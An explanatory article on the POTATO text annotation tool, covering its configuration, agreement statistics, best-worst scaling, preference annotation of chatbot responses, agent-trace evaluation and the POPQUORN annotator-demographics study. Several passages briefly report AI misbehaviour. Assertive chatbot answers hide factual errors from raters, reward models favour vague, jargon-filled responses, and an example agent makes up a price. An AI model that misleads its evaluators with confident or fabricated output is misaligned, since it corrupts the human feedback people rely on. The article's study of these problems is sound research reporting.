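# Jiaxin Pei's POTATO text annotation tool and its uses

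## What POTATO is and how a labelling task is set up

POTATO, the Portable Text Annotation Tool, is a free program for collecting human labels on text and, increasingly, images, audio, video and the outputs of AI systems. A researcher runs it on their own computer or server, and annotators label the data in a web browser. Jiaxin Pei, David Jurgens and five colleagues presented it in 2022 at EMNLP, a major conference on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems for human language.

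### Labels, annotators and agreement

Annotation means attaching labels, ratings, marked passages or rewritten text to items of data. An annotator might label an online comment as toxic or harmless, rate an email's politeness from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two chatbot responses. Some annotators are researchers or trained students. Others are members of the public recruited through crowdsourcing platforms such as Prolific, websites that connect researchers with large numbers of paid participants. Amazon Mechanical Turk, another such platform that many older studies used, closed on 30 September 2026.

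Language models depend on this work for training and testing. A model that detects toxic comments learns from comments that people have already sorted. Chatbot developers collect preference data, records of which of two or more responses people judged better, and train their models to produce the preferred kind. Testing either system requires comparing its output with human judgments that it was not trained on. Jurgens, Chen and Iyer (2026) still call annotated data "essential for training and evaluating NLP systems" in *Potato 2.0*, their paper on the tool's major revision. In their view, large language models have widened the range of data that researchers need to label.

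Many labelling tasks are subjective. Careful people can disagree about whether an email is polite without either being wrong. Researchers therefore often give each item to several annotators and measure how much they agree. Counting matching labels can be misleading. Suppose two annotators label 100 emails "polite" or "rude". Both label the same 90 "polite", and each labels a different five of the other ten "rude". They agree on 90% of the emails, but there is no email that both consider rude.

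Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, here 0.10. D_e is the disagreement expected if the same labels were shuffled at random, which is about 0.095 because nearly all the labels are "polite". Alpha is therefore about −0.05, slightly worse than chance, while perfect agreement would give 1. For ratings, researchers can weight disagreements by distance, so that a 1 and a 5 count as a larger disagreement than a 4 and a 5. A low alpha on a subjective task may come from careless annotators or from careful ones with different standards of politeness, and researchers can't tell which from alpha alone.

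### Where the tool came from

The code repository dates from 23 April 2020, according to the *potato* entry on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open software. The team then used the tool in its own studies for about two years before publishing it. Four of the seven authors, including Pei and Jurgens, worked at the University of Michigan's School of Information.

Pei, Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues (2022) argued in *POTATO* that each existing tool had a drawback. Some required access to an outside service, and several of those they tried required uploading the data to external servers. Doccano was free but had no templates, and the deployer (the researcher setting up the task) could not redesign its interface. Prodigy cost $390, and Tagtog cost at least $59 per person per month, which could exclude students and small groups. POTATO was designed to be free, run on the deployer's own machine and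 let the deployer change every part of the page.

Label Studio and doccano also had free versions, so price alone never set POTATO apart. In October 2026 its makers promoted it more for its research features. On their comparison page, they note that Label Studio offers agreement scoring and review of disagreements only in its paid edition, and that the free edition has received only security patches since March 2026. Prodigy calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, but costs about $490 outside academia. The makers also rate doccano as simpler and quicker to deploy for basic text labelling, and INCEpTION, another free tool, as the strongest for complex linguistic annotation. These concessions are more informative than the page's long columns of ticks, because the makers chose the features to compare and filled in the ticks themselves.

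### From a file of emails to a set of ratings

Take a researcher who wants politeness ratings for a collection of emails. The first ingredient is a data file, in which every email has a unique ID:

```json
[
  {"id": "email_001", "text": "Could you send the figures by Friday? Many thanks."},
  {"id": "email_002", "text": "I need the figures by Friday."}
]
```

The ID links each rating to its email. The file can also have other columns, such as the date or the sender's job, which POTATO includes in the output.

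The second ingredient is the configuration file, written in YAML, a plain-text format of named settings. This one follows Potato's *Quick Start Guide* and the settings in Potato's *Configuration Reference*:

```yaml
annotation_task_name: Email politeness
task_dir: .
data_files:
  - data/emails.json
item_properties:
  id_key: id
  text_key: text
output_annotation_dir: annotation_output/

host: 0.0.0.0
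port: 8000
login:
  type: url_direct
  url_argument: PROLIFIC_PID
user_config:
  allow_all_users: true
  users: []

assignment_strategy: random
max_annotations_per_user: 50
max_annotations_per_item: 3

annotation_schemes:
  - annotation_type: likert
    name: politeness
    description: How polite is this email?
    min_label: Not at all polite
    max_label: Very polite
    size: 5
```

The first block gives the task's name, the location of the emails and the folder for the results. The last block defines the question. Its annotation scheme, the form in which annotators give their label, is a Likert scale, here a row of five points between two labelled ends. To collect written comments as well, a deployer would add a second entry under `annotation_schemes`.

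The command `potato start email_politeness/config.yaml -p 8000` starts the server, which sends pages to annotators' browsers and stores what they enter. The server loads the emails and turns each scheme into part of a web page, which it places in an HTML template. The default template suits ordinary tasks, but for unusual ones the deployer writes a different template and marks where the text and questions should go.

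Annotators reach the page through a link. Prolific can add each participant's ID to that link under the name `PROLIFIC_PID`, and the `login` lines make POTATO use the ID as the username, so participants need no separate account. POTATO's developers now call this the legacy method and also provide a dedicated Prolific connection. The `host` line is needed because by default only the deployer's own computer can reach the server.

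POTATO then assigns emails at random, with at most 50 emails per person and three people per email. Someone who logs out and returns resumes at the first email they haven't rated. The server saves each person's answers to `user_state.json` in a folder named after their username, and with one more setting it also exports the results as a spreadsheet-style table. The deployer can also add consent forms and background questions before or after the ratings.

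### Custom layouts and shared set-ups

Some early studies needed more than the default page. Pei and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Julia Mendelsohn, Ceren Budak and David Jurgens of how social media posts frame immigration, meaning which aspects of it they emphasize. Annotators chose among 27 classes in three groups, and the researchers had to design a layout that made such a long list workable. In another 2021 study, by Xingyao Wang and Jurgens, the possible answers were animated GIFs.

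A multilingual study needs a version of the same task in each language. A deployer can put the translated instructions in one sheet, and a script included with POTATO generates a site for each language. The team used this for a shared research task on the perceived intimacy of tweets in several languages.

The configuration file holds the wording of the question, the scale and the assignment rules, so a researcher who publishes it gives others most of what they need to run the same task with new annotators. It includes details that methods sections often leave out, such as the labels at the ends of a scale. POTATO's developers invite researchers to submit their set-ups to a public collection, and anyone can download a project from it with a single command.

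Besides the configuration file, repeating a study requires the original data, any custom template, a comparable group of annotators and the Potato version number. Version 2.0.0 stopped accepting JSON configurations, made the `task_dir` setting compulsory and renamed one annotation type, according to its *Release Notes*. A configuration from 2022 will usually need converting before it runs on the current software, and Potato's makers supply a command for this.

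### Versions and licences

The 2022 release had eight annotation schemes: checkboxes, single choice, drop-down lists, Likert scales, numbers, free text, marked passages, and best-worst scaling, in which annotators pick the best and worst items from a small set. Potato 2.0, which Jurgens, Michael Chen and Lina Iyer presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, has 39 types of annotation task, including several for judging AI agents. Pei is not an author of that paper. The makers counted 80 schemes in October 2026.

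The software moved to version 2 some months before the paper. In December 2025, the newest version on Cloudsmith's *potato-annotation* package page was 1.2.2.4, then about a year old. By 26 March 2026, the project's front page described a feature introduced in version 2.3.0. The first version 2 packages therefore probably appeared in the winter of 2025–26.

POTATO's licence has changed twice. The tool came out in 2022 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the code. Its makers later switched to Polyform Shield, which forbids using the code to compete with them. This did not affect ordinary academic labelling, and under the terms in the Potato README, a company could still label its own data. A programmer could keep a modified copy for personal use but could not release it to the public. Building POTATO into a commercial service or a crowdsourcing platform required a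 separate paid licence.

Potato was still under the Polyform Shield licence in late March 2026, but version 2.6.0 switched to the GNU General Public License, according to that version's *Release Notes*. Public and commercial adaptations are now legal, but anyone who distributes one must release its source code under the same licence.

### How newcomers fared with the set-up

POTATO's makers have always presented it as easy to set up. On the Potato package page for version 2.1.0, they gave the setup time as "minutes", against "hours/days" for other tools. Ease of setup matters because researchers may skip human judgments if collecting them takes too much work to set up. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) found no human evaluation in 55 of 82 machine translation papers from 2025 conferences, which they attributed partly to the trouble of setting one up.

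Vilém Zouhar and Tom Kocmi built Pearmut, a rival tool for judging translations. To test it, they asked five NLP researchers to set up the same small study in five tools, in random order. None of the researchers had particular experience with any of the tools. The study was meant to find out which of two systems translated English into German better. The researchers timed each stage and could ask for help with any step that took more than ten minutes. Afterwards they scored each tool from 0 to 10.

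| Tool | Gave up | Mean time of those who finished | Ease of use | Customisable | Fit for translation | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearmut | 0 of 5 | 11 min | 9.0 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Label Studio | 0 of 5 | 19 min | 8.0 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Factgenie | 1 of 5 | 20 min | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Appraise | 2 of 5 | 25 min | 4.4 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| POTATO | 2 of 5 | 23 min | 3.8 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

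POTATO ranked last for ease, and its 23-minute average understates the difficulty because it leaves out the two people who gave up. Installation took only one to six minutes, but the three who finished then spent 14 to 22 minutes preparing the task, compared with 7 to 12 minutes for all five in Label Studio. This suggests that newcomers lose time on the configuration file, which is meant to make POTATO easy to use.

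Most of the gap between the average ease scores comes from two researchers who gave up on POTATO without getting it running. They scored it 0 and 2 for ease, and gave Label Studio 10 and 9. Two others found the tools equally easy, and one of them finished sooner with POTATO, in 22 minutes compared with 33 with Label Studio.

The exact figures deserve caution. Zouhar and Kocmi say that five people are too few for statistical conclusions, and their table of features rates POTATO's set-up complexity as "low" and Label Studio's as "medium", the reverse of what their participants found. They also make a competing tool, and they chose the task it was built for. But the unfamiliar task cannot fully explain the trouble participants had with POTATO, because Label Studio is not a specialist translation tool either, and all five managed with it. The timing test that POTATO's makers ran in 2022 could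 not have revealed this trouble, because it left out the time spent installing and learning each tool.

It is also unclear which version of POTATO the participants used. Their instructions gave the code repository's address but no version number. If they installed the standard package before the winter release of version 2, they got 1.2.2.4. The current version includes a scheme for marking errors in a text by type and severity, which is a common way to evaluate translations. The score of 3.0 for fit may therefore no longer apply.

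Zouhar and Kocmi also gave the job to an AI coding agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It wrote a working set-up script for Pearmut and for Label Studio, but not for POTATO or the other two. POTATO's documentation now has a section for coding agents, with a machine-readable list of every valid setting. An agent or a person can check a configuration file against this list before starting the server.

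## Ratings, best-worst choices and preferences between AI responses

A deployer can ask the same question in several forms, and the form limits what they can learn from the answers. Of the eight schemes in the 2022 release, only best-worst scaling always has annotators compare items with one another.

### What each question records

Annotators using the five-point politeness scale read one email at a time and give each a number. The ratings record an absolute level, so if every email is rude, all the numbers are low. But people use scales differently, and one person's 4 may be another's 3. *You are an expert annotator*, a 2024 paper on emotion intensity, attributes part of this inconsistency to annotators' preferences for particular parts of the scale. *Baby Bear* (2024), which compares rating methods, notes that an annotator's rating can also depend on the items that came before.

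A pairwise comparison shows two emails and asks which is more polite, so annotators don't need to agree on what a rating of 4 means. But the answer "A" doesn't show whether A is slightly or far more polite, or whether either email is polite at all. The number of possible pairs, N(N − 1)/2 for N items, also grows quickly, from 4,950 for 100 emails to 499,500 for 1,000.

The 2022 release could display two documents side by side, and version 2.2.0 added pairwise comparison as a separate annotation scheme. According to Potato's *Pairwise Comparison Annotation* guide, annotators click A or B, and the deployer can add a "no preference" button. The deployer can also replace the buttons with a slider, for example from −3 (A is much better) to 3 (B is much better). This records how strong the preference is, but different annotators may again use the scale differently. In another mode, described in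 Potato's *Multi-Dimensional Pairwise Comparison* guide, annotators choose separately on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

### The arithmetic of best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, annotators see a few items at a time, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. Louviere developed the method in 1991 from earlier work in mathematical psychology, according to *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017). If an annotator picks email A as the most polite of four and D as the least, they have ranked A above B, C and D, and B and C above D. Two choices therefore give the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C.

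The simplest way to turn these choices into scores is to count them:

score = (times best − times worst) / times shown

If an email appears in eight sets, and annotators choose it as best five times and as worst once, its score is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. Scores range from −1 to 1.

| Email | Times shown | Times best | Times worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
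| C | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

B and C have the same score for different reasons. Nobody picked B as the politest or rudest email, while C was picked as the politest in four sets and the rudest in four others. Perhaps some annotators found C's breezy tone friendly and others found it disrespectful. Potato's results file keeps the best and worst counts, so a deployer can spot C. But the counts alone can't show whether annotators disagreed about C or whether it appeared beside politer emails in some sets than in others.

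An email's score also depends on the other emails in the collection. Annotators choose exactly one best and one worst item from every set, so if all the emails appear equally often, their scores average zero however polite they are. The mildest of 100 rude emails could score close to 1, and its score would fall if the researcher added polite emails to the collection.

By default, Potato draws twice as many sets as there are items, according to its *Best-Worst Scaling (BWS)* guide. For 100 emails that means 200 sets of four, so each email appears eight times on average. Scoring by counting gives an email the same credit for beating three rude emails as for beating three polite ones. Potato therefore also offers two statistical models that take the other items in each set into account. One of them, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each item a strength s and assumes that A beats B with probability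 s_A/(s_A + s_B).

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared the two methods for judging how positive or negative terms are. They measured split-half reliability by dividing the annotations at random into two halves, calculating scores from each half and checking how closely the two sets of scores matched. Three best-worst annotations per term were as reliable as ten ratings per term. The saving in work is smaller than this suggests, because each best-worst annotation requires reading four terms, so three annotations mean twelve readings, against ten for the ratings. The extra reading matters little for single words but could cancel out the advantage for long emails.

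### Pei's two studies of intimacy

In *Quantifying Intimacy in Language*, Pei and Jurgens (2020) used best-worst scaling in POTATO to measure how intimate questions are. They arranged 2,247 questions from Reddit and 150 from books, films and Twitter into 8,563 sets of four, with each question appearing in at least 12 sets. Comparing every possible pair would have taken almost 2.9 million judgments. They calculated the scores with iterative Luce spectral ranking, an algorithm that works from the pairwise orderings, instead of the counting formula.

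Two annotators did all the labelling. They trained for three rounds and discussed every disagreement. They both labelled 212 sets, then divided the rest between them. Krippendorff's alpha on the shared sets was 0.548. Pei and Jurgens argue that alpha understates the quality of best-worst data, because annotators have to choose arbitrarily when all four questions are equally impersonal. Their choices then disagree, but over many sets those questions correctly end up with similar scores.

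The split-half correlation was higher, at 0.776. But both annotators contributed to each half, so this shows that their combined scores were stable, not that other people would have given the same ones. Pei and Jurgens then trained a language model on the scores and applied it to 80.5 million questions. They found, for example, that people on Twitter ask close friends and strangers more intimate questions than they ask acquaintances. All of these results depend on a standard of intimacy that the two annotators worked out together.

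Pei, Silva and colleagues (2022) later used ratings instead to label the intimacy of tweets in ten languages, also with POTATO, for *SemEval 2023 Task 9*. SemEval is a series of competitions in which research teams build systems for the same language task. In pilot studies, alpha was 0.38 for a five-point scale, 0.36 for best-worst scaling and 0.25 for a seven-point scale, and Pei's team used the five-point scale. By Pei and Jurgens's own argument, arbitrary choices lower alpha for best-worst scaling, so similar alphas don't show that the ratings and best-worst scores were equally good. Split-half reliability would have been a fairer comparison.

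The team recruited first-language speakers on Prolific and had seven people rate each tweet. The final dataset has 13,372 tweets, with an average split-half correlation of 0.68. *WADER at SemEval-2023 Task 9*, a 2023 paper by one of the competing teams, reports that three quarters of the training tweets scored 2.67 or less out of 5, so most of the tweets were not very intimate. Best-worst scores could not have shown this, because they would have averaged about zero however intimate the tweets were.

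Averaged ratings can hide disagreement too. For tweets with at least five ratings, the team removed the highest and lowest before averaging. In the four languages used only for testing (Hindi, Korean, Dutch and Arabic), they also dropped the 15% to 40% of tweets whose ratings varied widely. Alpha was 0.48 to 0.61 in those languages, compared with 0.43 to 0.52 in the other six, and the filtering may explain the difference. Pei and Jurgens studied such disagreement again in their 2023 dataset POPQUORN, for which new annotators rated comments that already had best-worst scores.

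### What a quality score leaves out

Chatbot developers often reduce human judgment to a single score or choice per response. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used an annotation page based on POTATO to test what such a score captures. Annotators saw two responses to the same prompt, so they could compare them, but gave each a separate absolute rating from 1 to 5.

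The first experiment covered 900 responses, written by four language models and by people, with 4,440 annotations including quality checks. One group of crowdworkers gave overall scores, and another marked whether each response contained any of ten types of error. Hosking and colleagues then calculated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less, so a response with serious mistakes could still score highly.

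The second experiment covered 1,500 responses and 7,200 annotations. The models had hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language. The researchers checked 300 responses themselves to estimate how many errors the crowdworkers missed.

| Style of response | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
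| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style, too few to establish that assertive responses contained more errors. But the gap between the crowdworkers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is too wide to be due to chance. Time pressure may have contributed to this gap. The instructions asked crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the payment rates imply that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of responses.

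In the same study, when crowdworkers had to look for errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed the errors more closely. Crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in responses that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong prompt, although the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the request. POTATO makes it easy to put several questions on one page, but the answer to one can then influence the next. Hosking and colleagues avoided this by giving different questions to different people.

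The models in the study, including Falcon 40B and Llama 2, are long out of date, so its error rates apply only to chatbots from 2023. The bias among human judges has persisted. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, a 2025 study, found that people trust confident answers too much in several languages. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites Hosking and colleagues' result alongside evidence that people prefer responses that agree with them.

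Models trained on human preferences can have stronger biases than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models, which are trained to predict which response people will prefer. These models chose vague and jargon-filled responses more often than human judges did. Better annotation pages may therefore reduce bias in human labels without removing it from the models trained on them.

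### Editing responses by hand

Annotators can also improve a response instead of judging it. In *onPanda*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three methods. In POTATO, annotators edited a model's response by hand until it was good enough to use for training. In Argilla, another annotation platform, they ranked four responses and noted whether the best was good enough. In onPanda, the team's own tool, they replaced the first wrong token (a word or part of a word), and the model then rewrote everything after it.

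Three annotators worked through 21 prompts that asked for descriptions of images. Each annotator used all three tools, on different prompts.

| Measure | POTATO | Argilla | onPanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt | 681 s | 336 s | 330 s |
| Mean time per prompt | 711 s | 684 s | 516 s |
| Prompts with a usable response | 21 | 11 | 21 |
| Preference pairs per prompt | 0.95 | 6 | 7.43 |
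| Change in perplexity | +36% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| Workload, from 0 to 10 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 3.1 |

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. A text that the model predicted with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. The model's own responses averaged 1.171, and the versions edited in POTATO averaged 1.596. These averages correspond to a typical token probability of about 85% and 63%, respectively.

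Yang and colleagues prefer low perplexity because they want training examples that resemble what the model itself would write. Perplexity doesn't measure quality, since a correct answer may have high perplexity because the model's own answer was wrong. They have not yet tested whether training on onPanda's data produces better models.

The experiment tests hand-editing at least as much as POTATO. Editing yields at most one preference pair per prompt, the original response and the edited one, while ranking four responses always yields six. A deployer could also have set up POTATO for comparisons, and a single best-worst choice among four responses would have given five pairs. Hand-editing is also slow in any tool when a mistake recurs through a long response, because the annotator must correct it every time. In onPanda, the annotator corrects it once, and the model usually stays consistent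 with the correction. Yang and colleagues concede that they compared complete workflows and can't separate the interface's effect from the method's.

onPanda's median time was 52% lower than POTATO's, but its mean, which determines the total time, was only 27% lower. The annotators were employees of StepFun, the company behind onPanda, though none had developed the tool. Human judges preferred onPanda's responses over POTATO's in 54.8% of comparisons, which is close to an even split given how few prompts there were.

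### Judging AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its trace is a record of the reasoning the model wrote, the actions it took and their results. Potato 2.0 can convert traces from 15 formats into items for annotation, according to Potato's guide to agent traces. Annotators can judge the whole run, a single step or a passage of text, or compare two agents on the same task. For example, they might record that a flight-booking agent succeeded, rate its efficiency and mark a price it made up.

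Annotators can judge individual steps to show where an agent's run went wrong. In an example from Potato's *Trajectory Evaluation* guide, an annotator marks a step as incorrect, labels the error "wrong tool", rates it as major and explains why. In Potato's *Web Agent Annotation* guide, annotators can also mark a step as "unnecessary".

In a quicker mode for evaluating coding agents, annotators mark only the first wrong step, and the software labels the rest automatically. This produces training data for process reward models, which score each step of an agent's work. But this mode can't record when an agent recovers from a mistake, so a deployer who cares about recovery needs the slower mode, in which annotators judge every step.

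Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, omits the text of the model's reasoning from its saved transcripts. Potato's developers checked 6,393 reasoning entries from 40 sessions and found no text in any of them, according to their *Coding Agent Trace Annotation* guide. Annotators of these transcripts can judge what the agent did but not the reasoning behind it. A researcher who needs the reasoning must capture it while the agent is running.

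Version 2.6.0 lets annotators correct a trace by hand and export the result as training data. Each annotator who edits a trace produces one record, according to Potato's guide to trajectory correction. The hand-corrected text may differ from the model's usual output, as it did in the onPanda experiment. The same version also lets a deployer have a language model judge the runs first, then compare its labels with those of people who haven't seen the model's judgments.

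In a live session, the annotator watches an agent work and can intervene. Potato's *Live Agent Interaction* guide describes a web agent that receives screenshots and chooses where to click or type. The annotator can pause the agent, send it instructions or take over the browser. At the end, the annotator rates its performance. With coding agents, the annotator can also return to an earlier point, change an instruction or an action, and compare the new attempt with the original. Because annotators can edit the commands the agent runs, Potato by default isolates those commands in a container without network access.

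Live sessions make agreement harder to measure. Two annotators who start with the same task may intervene at different moments and so rate different runs. Success after three hints is also a different result from success without help. Potato saves the instructions and takeovers with each trace, so a researcher can separate assisted runs from unassisted ones and give the same recording to several annotators.

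## Recording who the annotators are

Alongside labels, POTATO can collect information about who the annotators are, whether they understood the task, whether they paid attention and how long they took. On subjective tasks, researchers can use this information to investigate why alpha is low.

### From the consent page to the label

In the current version, a task runs as a series of phases, which the deployer lists in the configuration file. This example follows the documentation for Potato:

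```yaml
phases:
  order: [consent, instructions, annotation, background]
  consent:
    type: consent
    file: surveyflow/consent.json
  instructions:
    type: instructions
    file: surveyflow/instructions.json
  background:
    type: poststudy
    file: surveyflow/background.json
```

Each phase points to a file of text or questions, except `annotation`, which uses the questions under `annotation_schemes`. The 2022 release already had templates for consent pages and demographic questions, as Pei and colleagues describe.

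In this example, the background questions come last. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, used the same order to collect POPQUORN. For the task on offensive comments, participants read a warning, gave their consent, rated the comments, and then answered questions about themselves, which therefore could not prompt them to think about their age or race while rating.

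Because POTATO stores all of a person's answers under their username, a researcher can add the annotator's background to each label, as in this invented example:

| Annotator | Email | Politeness | Age | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_017 | email_001 | 4 | 60–64 | High school |
| p_017 | email_002 | 3 | 60–64 | High school |
| p_042 | email_001 | 3 | 25–29 | College degree |
| p_042 | email_002 | 1 | 25–29 | College degree |

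The table has four ratings from only two people. An analysis that treats the four rows as independent evidence about age or education will make its results look more certain than they are, and this problem affects the main results from POPQUORN.

### Tests with one right answer

Before the main task, people take a qualification test made up of questions to which the deployer knows the answers, and only those who pass can continue. Attention tests appear among the ordinary items to catch people who click without reading. The current version can also compare annotators with experts on a set of "gold standard" items, according to Potato's *Quality Control Features*. A time tracker can also help identify careless work. The median POPQUORN participant took 13 minutes to rate 50 comments, or about 16 seconds each, so the ratings of someone who finished in two minutes would be worth checking.

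Qualification tests suit tasks with correct answers, but on a subjective task they can remove careful people who hold a minority view. Suppose a test has five borderline comments and requires at least four "right" answers to pass. People in one group give the "right" answer to each comment 80% of the time, while people in a smaller group with a different sense of what is offensive do so 60% of the time. About 74% of the first group will pass, but only 34% of the second. If the second group made up 10% of applicants, it will make up about 5% of annotators. Agreement among the remaining annotators will probably rise, and the researcher may take this as a sign of better data.

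Statistical filters can also exclude annotators for disagreeing with the rest. Pei and Jurgens piloted the offensiveness task with eight people and used MACE, a program that estimates each annotator's competence from how well their labels fit with everyone else's. They removed one person who scored below 0.1. Such a low cut-off probably catches only people who answer almost at random, but a higher one would start to exclude dissenters.

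Even factual answer keys contain mistakes. One POPQUORN task used questions from SQuAD, a standard reading test for language models. Pei and Jurgens checked 50 questions on which the crowdworkers' combined answer differed from the official one. In eight, the crowdworkers were right and the official answer was wrong.

In a subjective task, a safer attention test is an item that includes the answer to give, such as "choose 5 for this item". Anyone who reads the instruction can pass, whatever they think of the emails. A qualification test can likewise check whether people understood the instructions rather than whether they share the researcher's taste.

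### The POPQUORN dataset

POPQUORN contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people in the United States, whom Pei and Jurgens recruited through Prolific and paid $12 an hour. Prolific matched the sample to the US population by sex, age and race.

| Task | Items | Annotators | Annotations | Average per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how offensive a Reddit comment is | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 | 8.7 |
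| Answer a question by marking text in a passage | 1,000 | 459 | 4,576 | 4.6 |
| Rewrite a work email to be more polite | 1,429 | 257 | 2,346 | 1.6 |
| Rate how polite an email is | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 | 6.7 |

The emails came from Enron, a US energy company. The fourth task included the rewritten versions from the third, which raters gave an average of 3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for the originals.

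Alpha was 0.29 for offensiveness and 0.43 for politeness. To find out whether the annotators' backgrounds explained some of this disagreement, Pei and Jurgens used a mixed-effects regression:

rating = starting value + gender + race + age + education + item + error

The "item" term gives every comment or email its own baseline, so people who happened to receive harsher comments don't look stricter than they are. The other terms estimate how much each group's ratings differ from those of a reference group when the other characteristics are the same. These are the main estimates, in points on the five-point scale:

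| Group | Compared with | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Asian | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| White | Asian | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| Women | Men | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 |
| Aged 60–64 | Aged 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| College degree | High school | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.15 |

Black annotators rated the same comment 0.18 points more offensive, on average, than Asian annotators of the same gender, age and education. On the reading task, which was scored from 0 to 1, people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those with a high school education, and Black, Hispanic and White participants scored lower than Asian participants. Pei and Jurgens point to unequal education and economic opportunity in the US as a possible cause, but they could not test this with their survey.

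A sample that matches the population on three characteristics can still differ from it on others. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) drew three offensiveness ratings per comment from POPQUORN. Only 2% of those ratings came from people who identified as Hispanic or Latino, a group that makes up almost a fifth of the US population. The US census asks about Hispanic origin separately from race, which may explain why a sample matched by race included so few Hispanic or Latino annotators.

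Pei and Jurgens also conclude that Prolific is a reliable source of good annotations. Prolific supported the research, and Denison (2023) calls it "our study" in *Potato and Prolific*, a post on the company's website. The conclusion needs confirmation from researchers with no connection to Prolific.

### Whose views the Ruddit scores reflect

The 1,500 comments in the offensiveness task came from Ruddit, an earlier dataset with best-worst scores for 6,000 Reddit comments. Pei and Jurgens averaged the new ratings for each comment, and these averages had a correlation of 0.67 with the old scores. The two methods therefore largely agreed on which comments were more offensive, despite the low alpha.

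Pei and Jurgens then averaged the ratings of each racial group separately. The correlation with Ruddit was 0.66 for White annotators but about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. They concluded that White people had probably done most of the Ruddit labelling.

But the groups differed greatly in size. In Schäfer and colleagues' sample, 75% of the ratings came from White annotators, 12% from Black annotators and 7% from Asian annotators. With 8.7 ratings per comment, that is about six or seven White ratings, one Black rating and fewer than one Asian rating. A single rating is noisier than an average of six or seven, and this noise lowers the correlation between two groups' ratings even when the groups hold identical views.

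A standard formula shows how large the effect could be. If a single rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Taking the alpha of 0.29 as a rough value for ρ, the average of 6.6 ratings has a reliability of 0.73. A correlation shrinks with the square root of reliability. If Black annotators had exactly the same views as White annotators but supplied one rating per comment, their expected correlation with Ruddit would be

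0.66 × √(0.29 / 0.73) ≈ 0.42

Some comments had two or more ratings from Black annotators, which would raise this figure to somewhat under 0.5. The number of ratings could therefore explain most of the gap, perhaps all of it. Pei and Jurgens did not correct for this. A fair comparison would recalculate the correlation using one randomly chosen rating from a White annotator for each comment. Without this, the correlations are weak evidence about who labelled Ruddit.

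### How much demographics explain

Another weakness is that the regression has a baseline for each comment but not for each annotator. Some people are strict about everything. Each person rated about 50 comments, so if a few of the Black annotators happened to be strict, their hundreds of ratings would look like strong evidence of a racial difference.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reran the offensiveness regression with a baseline for each annotator. None of the demographic differences remained statistically significant. The estimate for Black annotators relative to Asian annotators barely changed, at +0.19, but its standard error, which measures the uncertainty, rose from 0.045 to 0.160. The plausible range now runs from about −0.13 to +0.50, so the data are compatible with no difference and also with a larger one than Pei and Jurgens reported. Recruiting more people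 from each group would narrow this range much more than collecting more ratings from the same people.

Maurer and colleagues did not rerun the politeness regression, which left out the same baseline. If its standard errors grew by the same factor of about 3.5, the effect of a college degree would still be significant, but the small difference between women and men would not. This is only a rough guess, but it suggests the education result is more robust than most.

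The same problem affects a later claim about gender. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that men in POPQUORN rated comments as significantly more offensive than women did, although Pei and Jurgens had found no significant difference. The newer result comes from a chi-squared test, which treats every rating as independent.

Annotators' backgrounds may matter more for some comments than for others. In a larger analysis that included features of the text, Maurer and colleagues found no reliable effect of any demographic characteristic alone, but hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. Moral values also predicted ratings in a different dataset, where how strongly annotators cared about protecting vulnerable people had a reliable effect in both halves of the sample. A deployer who wants to explain disagreement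 could therefore ask annotators about their attitudes to the topic as well as their age and race.

Even a real difference between groups may be of little use for predicting one person's rating. If ratings typically differ from the average by about one point, a gap of 0.2 points between two equally large groups accounts for only 1% of the variation. Assuming that each member of a group behaves like the group's average is known as the ecological fallacy.

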